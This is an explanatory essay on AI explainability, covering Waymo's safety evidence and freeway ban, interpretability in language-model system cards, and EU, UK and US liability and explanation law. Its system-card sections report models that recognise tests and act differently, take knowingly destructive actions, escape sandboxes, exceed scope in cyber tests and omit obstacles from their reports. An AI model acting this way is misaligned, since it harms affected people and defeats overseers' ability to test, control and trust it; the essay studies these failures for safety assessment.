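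Even a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail the zero-crash test, since it would have a 78% chance of at least one fatal crash in 300 million miles. The larger mileage requirements could also take a long time to meet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At 100 million miles every seven months, 3 billion miles would take more than 17 years, and Waymo would replace its software many times in that period. Its figures already combine miles driven by different software versions.

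Developers therefore need indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Developers can gather this kind of evidence before a car has driven a mile, but it depends on how realistic the simulation is and covers only the kinds of crash that people have already had.

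### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing two incidents. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

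The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. In safety-case terms, freeways were outside the scope. Waymo said the construction incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics even if those had covered freeways. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already made the similar point that dashboards of average results can understate unusual cases.

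Finding the hazard didn't require looking inside the software. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). In April and May 2026, several cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. The November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

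The company lacked good evidence that the repair worked. An update can teach the software to recognise closures in general, or only closures that resemble those of the spring. The scanner mark at the second hospital posed the same problem. Testing on cases from elsewhere worked there and would be a sensible start here. Knowing which features the software uses to recognise a closure would help engineers choose those cases. The statements CBS News quotes describe what the cars did but don't explain what went wrong in the software, so it's hard to say how much inspecting the software would have added.

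Past crashes show some of what investigators can learn without examining a system's internal logic. A writer for Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and where a Waymo did contribute, it had usually been too cautious. An outsider could establish this from the reports alone. In one crash, however, a Waymo had stopped on a freeway that it wasn't equipped to use. Two drivers later collided while one was trying to get around the Waymo, and a pickup truck then went off the road. The Waymo was there because of a routing error, which outsiders couldn't have established by watching the car.

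### What regulators ask for

For California to lift the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It could meet these conditions without explaining how the software produces this behaviour.

In June 2024, the US, Canadian and British regulators of medical devices published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles, which aren't binding, ask for information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A device whose logic nobody can explain could therefore still meet them.

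A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations for the people who operate a system from those for engineers and accident investigators. A pilot may need an explanation within seconds, in a form that helps with the next decision. An investigator has weeks but can use only what the system recorded, so the agency also asks applicants to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

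The recording requirement may matter more than it seems. If a system doesn't save its inputs and software version, nobody can run the same computation again after an accident, so even a perfect method for interpreting networks would be of little use.

### Looking inside language models before release

The statistical argument for driverless cars relies on a car driving the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Developers of language models can't assume this, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. This gives them a reason, which a car company may not have, to look at the model's activations.

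Their findings appear in system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Some developers also publish separate risk reports. Anthropic (2026) structured an April risk report much like a safety case, with a threat model, an assessment method and several kinds of evidence.

One of the company's newer tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. It works in two steps:

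1. A copy of the language model turns one of the original model's activations into a written description.
2. Another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about it. But training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its answers didn't show it.

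Anthropic used a related tool on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, notes that the tool may produce false statements, and that the investigators gave more weight to concepts that appeared consistently in its output. They also steered the model with emotion vectors, which gives better evidence about causes than a description does. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common.

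Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This helps whoever has to correct the behaviour, because clearer instructions may be enough if a model doesn't represent an action as forbidden, but will probably do less if it does and acts anyway.

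Release decisions that depended on such evidence are harder to find. The clearest change in Anthropic's conclusions came in September, when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the card for the 5.1 models. Anthropic based this change on a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not on anything found in the models' activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

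Records of behaviour also helped show how widespread such problems were. After four incidents, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as severe.

### Tests that a model recognises

The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows why Anthropic still wants the internal evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or passwords outside it in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested,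 which makes it harder to predict what it will do in real use.

Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness. An investigating program with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong article, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

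Awareness may not explain the whole improvement in the sandbox. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence, though, because the two sets of tests were different.

cheema's main complaint is that the card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might take risks because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Researchers can measure the effect by steering a model so that it no longer represents the situation as a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deception increased more than it had in earlier models.

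An invented example shows how a developer might use such evidence in a safety case. The developer runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, if the model behaves the same way in use. If awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the conversations, a cautious analyst might rely only on the other 5,700. The limit then rises modestly, to 5.3 in 10,000. The larger risks are that the tools missed some cases of awareness, and that the remaining conversations looked less like tests because they contained fewer temptations to cause harm.

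Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Its evidence included interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages from the company's November card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz regards similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

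### Amodei, Nanda and how much to rely on internals

The best-known case for relying on internals is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people can't rule out harmful behaviour in a model whose mechanisms they don't understand. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would control the behaviour that testers see. Amodei compares testing for deception by conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also argues that developers can find prompts that get past a model's safeguards only by trial and error, whereas a view of the internals might let them block all such prompts systematically.

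Amodei's long-term hope is an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find many kinds of problem at once. His evidence was mainly that the tools had improved quickly. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of the teams in the hidden-objective audit had made good use of interpretability. He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He opposed legally mandating such scans because it wasn't yet clear what a law should require.

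Amodei, writing about generative models, also said that opacity keeps AI out of safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. Waymo's record shows that a company can get a learned system into such a setting without understanding its internal logic, if it can restrict where the system operates and count what goes wrong. A general-purpose model has no comparable operating area, so its developer can't limit its safety claim in the same way.

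Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agrees that models may deceive people but doubts that interpretability will reliably catch them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He thinks people have held tests of behaviour to a strict standard but assumed, without checking, that interpretability would meet it. He recommends using interpretability as one of several methods.

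In March 2025 his team reported disappointing results from an attempt to use sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on the raw activations worked very well, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes that used a few of the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. As a result, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This counts against sparse autoencoders more than against looking at activations, since probes on raw activations also need white-box access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that July, Nanda called probes "really boring" and said that they work.

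The team changed direction more broadly at the end of that year. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods it could test on concrete safety tasks. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Amodei and Nanda disagree more about how good the tools can become than about present practice. The system cards of 2026 fit Nanda's portfolio better than Amodei's scan. The tools revealed that models were aware of being tested without saying so, but Anthropic still based its risk ratings on several kinds of evidence. The system cards don't show that a reliable scan is impossible, and Amodei's deadline has not yet passed.

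Combining several checks helps more when they miss different models. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same models, 20% still do. A second behavioural test may therefore add little if a model can recognise both tests. As far as anyone knows, activations are harder for a model to disguise than answers, so a fairly weak internal check could add more to a safety case than another good behavioural test. A developer who relies on an internal check in this way should have to show that it catches models the behavioural tests miss.

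## Liability for harm and the legal duty to explain decisions

If someone gets hurt despite a developer's safety case, a court may have to decide who pays. Guidotti and colleagues thought that explanation would be "an immense help" to companies in managing this liability too. Whether they were right depends largely on what an injured person has to prove and which side loses when nobody can explain what the software did. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes companies pay for damage that their defective products cause, rewrote the rules on both points.

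### An overdose on an app's advice

In a hypothetical case, a company launches an app in March 2027 that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. A neural network on the company's servers calculates each dose from the user's glucose readings, recent exercise and reported carbohydrate intake. One evening the app recommends 14 units to a man who normally takes about 6. He takes them, his blood sugar falls too far, and he faints and breaks his hip. He says he entered a meal of 40 grams of carbohydrate. The company suspects he typed 140, but it recorded only the dose.

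Under the directive, software is a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that cloud services count too, so the app is covered even though the network stays on the company's servers. The man has to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many commentaries, including Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), give the cut-off as 9 December, the date in the original wording, which lawmakers corrected in May 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to products that reached the market before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

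Under Article 7 of the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider what the public at large can expect, which may differ from what this man expected. According to the directive's recitals, its explanatory preamble, a warning to check every dose with a doctor would not make an otherwise defective app safe. The recitals also undercut the defence that nobody programmed the network to recommend 14 units, since a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

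However, opacity alone does not make a product defective. Article 7 doesn't require products to be explainable. The man also can't win just by showing that a competitor sells a safer app with readable rules, because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make this one defective.

### Getting the evidence

If the man presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. His hospital records and the 14-unit recommendation would probably be enough. The order can also cover documents the company must compile from existing evidence, such as a list of similar incidents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. The company can also request evidence from him, such as the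 readings stored on his glucose sensor.

Most judges could do little with a file of network weights, so the court can require the company to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The company may not have to trace the network's computation, because the recitals refer to compiling and classifying evidence that is already available. Companies can make a misleading explanation look faithful, so the man's expert should ask for the underlying records along with any summary.

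Suppose the records list 20 earlier occasions when the app recommended more than twice a user's normal dose and the user became ill. Screenshots show that 13 of those users had entered their meals correctly. If nothing distinguishes the man's case from these, there is about a 65% chance that he entered his correctly too. That may not be enough to win, because national courts often require a high degree of probability. But Article 10 lets him rely on several presumptions, which the company may try to rebut.

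| What the man shows | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The app was defective |
| The app obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The app was defective |
| The app was defective, and his injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
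| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever he could not prove, or both |

The second row could help him only if the law required the company to log his entry, which it failed to record. The recitals treat a lack of legally required logging as a breach of a safety rule, but the general logging duty for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). He would have to find a logging duty in some other law.

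### When nobody can explain the dose

Lawmakers wrote the last row partly with AI in mind. The recitals list machine learning among technologies that can make a case too complex to prove in the usual way, and give the example of a causal link that a claimant could establish only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The man has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain which properties of the network cause it. He then has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, though 65% would probably be enough.

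If the court presumes both, the company has to prove that the app was sound or did not cause the injury, and the network's opacity makes this harder. The company's easiest reply is to rerun the app, which requires no understanding of the network. If it saved that version of the software and the man's glucose readings, it can enter a meal of 40 grams, then one of 140, and see which leads to 14 units. If only the larger meal does, he probably made a typing error.

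Without the readings, the company would have to argue that no plausible readings could have produced 14 units for a 40-gram meal. Tests can support this claim but can't establish it for every input. A readable limit in ordinary code could, even if the network remains a black box. If a line of code caps each dose at one unit per five grams of carbohydrate, the system can never recommend more than 8 units for a 40-gram meal, whatever the network calculates.

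Guidotti and colleagues were right that understanding a product can help its maker in court, although good records may often help as much. The benefit also depends on whether the product is sound. If the whole app were readable, the man might no longer be able to claim that proof was excessively difficult, and would then have to meet the usual standard of proof. But if the app's rules contained a dangerous error, his expert could find it by reading them.

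### Faults that nobody could have found

Even if the app was defective, the company can escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company that never looked for a fault can't rely on its own ignorance.

The relevant period can extend well beyond the launch because it includes the time when the product is within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. Suppose the accident happens in 2030, and researchers published a method in 2029 that would have exposed the fault. The company could have used the method and updated the app, so the defence would probably fail, even if nobody could have found the fault in 2027.

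The wording of the defence seems to imply that it will cover fewer faults as methods for inspecting networks improve, but no court has yet had the chance to test this. Judges would have to decide how reliable a method must be for a fault to count as discoverable. White-box tools helped investigators find some of the planted behaviours in AuditBench but not others, and a company could cite such results to argue that inspection would have missed its fault. The injured man might not need to win that argument, because the defence would also fail if an ordinary test could have revealed the fault.

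The defence may not be available everywhere. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude it, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. Eversheds Sutherland give the example of Hungary, which has limited the defence for pharmaceuticals.

### National laws and the UK proposal

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve other states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. A directive normally doesn't bind private companies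 until national law puts it into effect, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on the old rules.

The new laws will also differ between countries. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which should make it easier for claimants there to rely on the rule in the last row of the table.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring model has no claim under it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, as IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* reports. The Commission formally withdrew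 it in the second half of that year, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

Great Britain's product liability law dates from 1987. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on changing it on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products and will probably publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page. It is also asking whether AI models should count as products, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026).

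Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a Commission proposal for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The defendant can either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50% of the full amount, or try to rebut a presumption that the product was defective. Suppose the insulin case is worth £100,000, the man can prove causation, and there are no legal costs. If the company thinks it has a 60% chance of failing to rebut the presumption, contesting the defect will cost it £60,000 on average, so it should accept and pay £50,000. If a better account of the app's behaviour would cut the chance of failure to 30%, contesting will cost only £30,000 on average. Being able to explain the app would then save the company £20,000 on average in this case.

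The man would still have to prove causation by ordinary means. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the Commission does not propose a presumption of causation, although it invites views on one. The proposal is tougher on companies than the EU directive in another respect, because a court could find a product defective if it was materially more dangerous than others then available with comparable or greater benefits. Under that test, the availability of a safer competing product with readable rules could be decisive.

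### US lawsuits and insurance

In the United States, people have brought product liability claims over AI without having to show what happened inside a model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide. She alleged, among other faults, that the app failed to confirm users' ages. A court can decide whether an app checks ages, and whether it should, without tracing the language model's computations. This approach works for faults in the design around a model, but it would be less useful to someone who has to prove why a model recommended a particular dose of a drug.

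Some insurers see opacity as a reason not to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An underwriter at another insurer told the newspaper that the models were too much of a black box. Insurers don't usually need to understand how a product works to price its coverage, because they can rely on claims records, as the study of Waymo's insurance claims did. Their caution makes more sense for new products without claims records, and for a model so widely used that a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

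### The €10 phone contract

Product liability law does not cover the harm of being refused a loan or a phone contract. The GDPR instead lets anyone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a new or extended contract at €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had reached this result. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

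The agency had told CK her score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the agency gave her no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had already done its duty. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

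That court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that the agency had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in their thirties gets the same number of points for age.

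The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then check whether the formula reproduced other people's scores as well as her own.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received made her credit standing look very good, yet the profile used to refuse her a contract treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if people could not verify an explanation, any company could give them a false one. It asked the Court of Justice how much the law required.

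In February 2025 the judges ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not withhold an explanation on the grounds that the process was complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have altered the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. If the profile behind the refusal in fact differed from the result she had seen, the agency also had to explain the difference.

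Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a company takes its reasons from a surrogate that works differently from the scoring model, it has not explained the principles it applied. But the judges gave CK less power to check the explanation than the expert had recommended. They did not require the agency to give her the formula or other people's scores, so she may have to rely on an authority or court to compare the explanation with the model.

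The counterfactual option also lets the company choose which change to report. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points and has 44. She would have gained 10 points for living in another district, 8 for being older and 6 for being a man, and any one of these changes would have been enough. The company could truthfully tell her that another address would have changed the result. It would also have to tell her that it had used her age and sex, because the judgment requires an explanation that lets her understand which of her data went into the decision. But she might not learn that being a man would have been enough by itself.

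A company can find such counterfactuals by changing the inputs and looking at the outputs, even if its model is a neural network that nobody understands. The judgment therefore creates a strong duty to explain decisions but only a weak incentive to build models that people can understand.

### The AI Act and US credit law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using an AI system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment. People who believe that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give them this right.

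The right began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 kept that date, but under it the rules that determine which of these systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An organisation that receives a request before then can argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk, so the right will probably have little practical effect until that date. Some systems may remain outside it for longer, because the Act applies to systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

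In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Lenders must name the factors they actually used, even if the applicant may not see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

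The commentary also allows a lender that uses a points system to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for account age, where the average is 30, and 20 for debt, where the average is 28. Her shortfalls are 18 and 8, so the notice would put account age first.

A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender needs another way to rank the factors, such as SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a score may not show whether an older account would raise or lower the applicant's predicted risk. The notice avoids this problem because it names the factor but leaves out the direction of its effect, so it can be accurate and still not tell her what to change. The kind of counterfactual the European judges suggested would be more useful to her, if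 it involves something she can change.

### Who benefits from an explanation

In court, as in an audit, a company may choose explanations that protect it more than they inform anyone. After the insulin accident, the company could commission several analyses of its network and present the one that attributes the accident to the user. The injured man's expert can examine only what the court obtains. Faced with a similar imbalance, the Vienna court appointed its own expert, which is probably a better safeguard than asking the company for a longer explanation.

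Inspection can also create evidence against the company. Suppose an internal study would show that the app recommends too much insulin after long walks. If the company doesn't fix this, the fault will injure 50 people, each with a claim worth €200,000. The study would raise the share of them who win in court from 30% to 90%.

| What the company does | Expected cost if a repair costs €1 million | Expected cost if a repair costs €5 million |
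| --- | --- | --- |
| Never looks for the fault | €3 million | €3 million |
| Finds the fault and leaves it | €9 million | €9 million |
| Finds the fault and repairs it | €1 million | €5 million |

When the repair is cheap, the company should look for the fault and fix it. The internal study is dangerous to the company only if the company finds the fault and leaves it unrepaired. But when the repair costs €5 million, the company saves money by never looking, even though the repair would prevent €10 million in injuries.

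The EU directive weakens this incentive. Injured people don't need to prove that the company knew about the fault, and the presumptions in Article 10 should raise the share who win without an internal study. If 60% won, never looking would cost the company €6 million, and even the expensive repair would be worthwhile. Withholding an existing study is also risky, because a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But a company that never did the study has nothing to disclose.

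A company that inspects its models thoroughly will also find many things that look suspicious but mean nothing, and after an accident a claimant's lawyer can pick out the one that looks most like a warning. Matheson advises life science companies to preserve key evidence about product safety and their decisions. For a company that inspects its models, this would include a record of how it tested each suspicious finding and its reasons for dismissing any of them.
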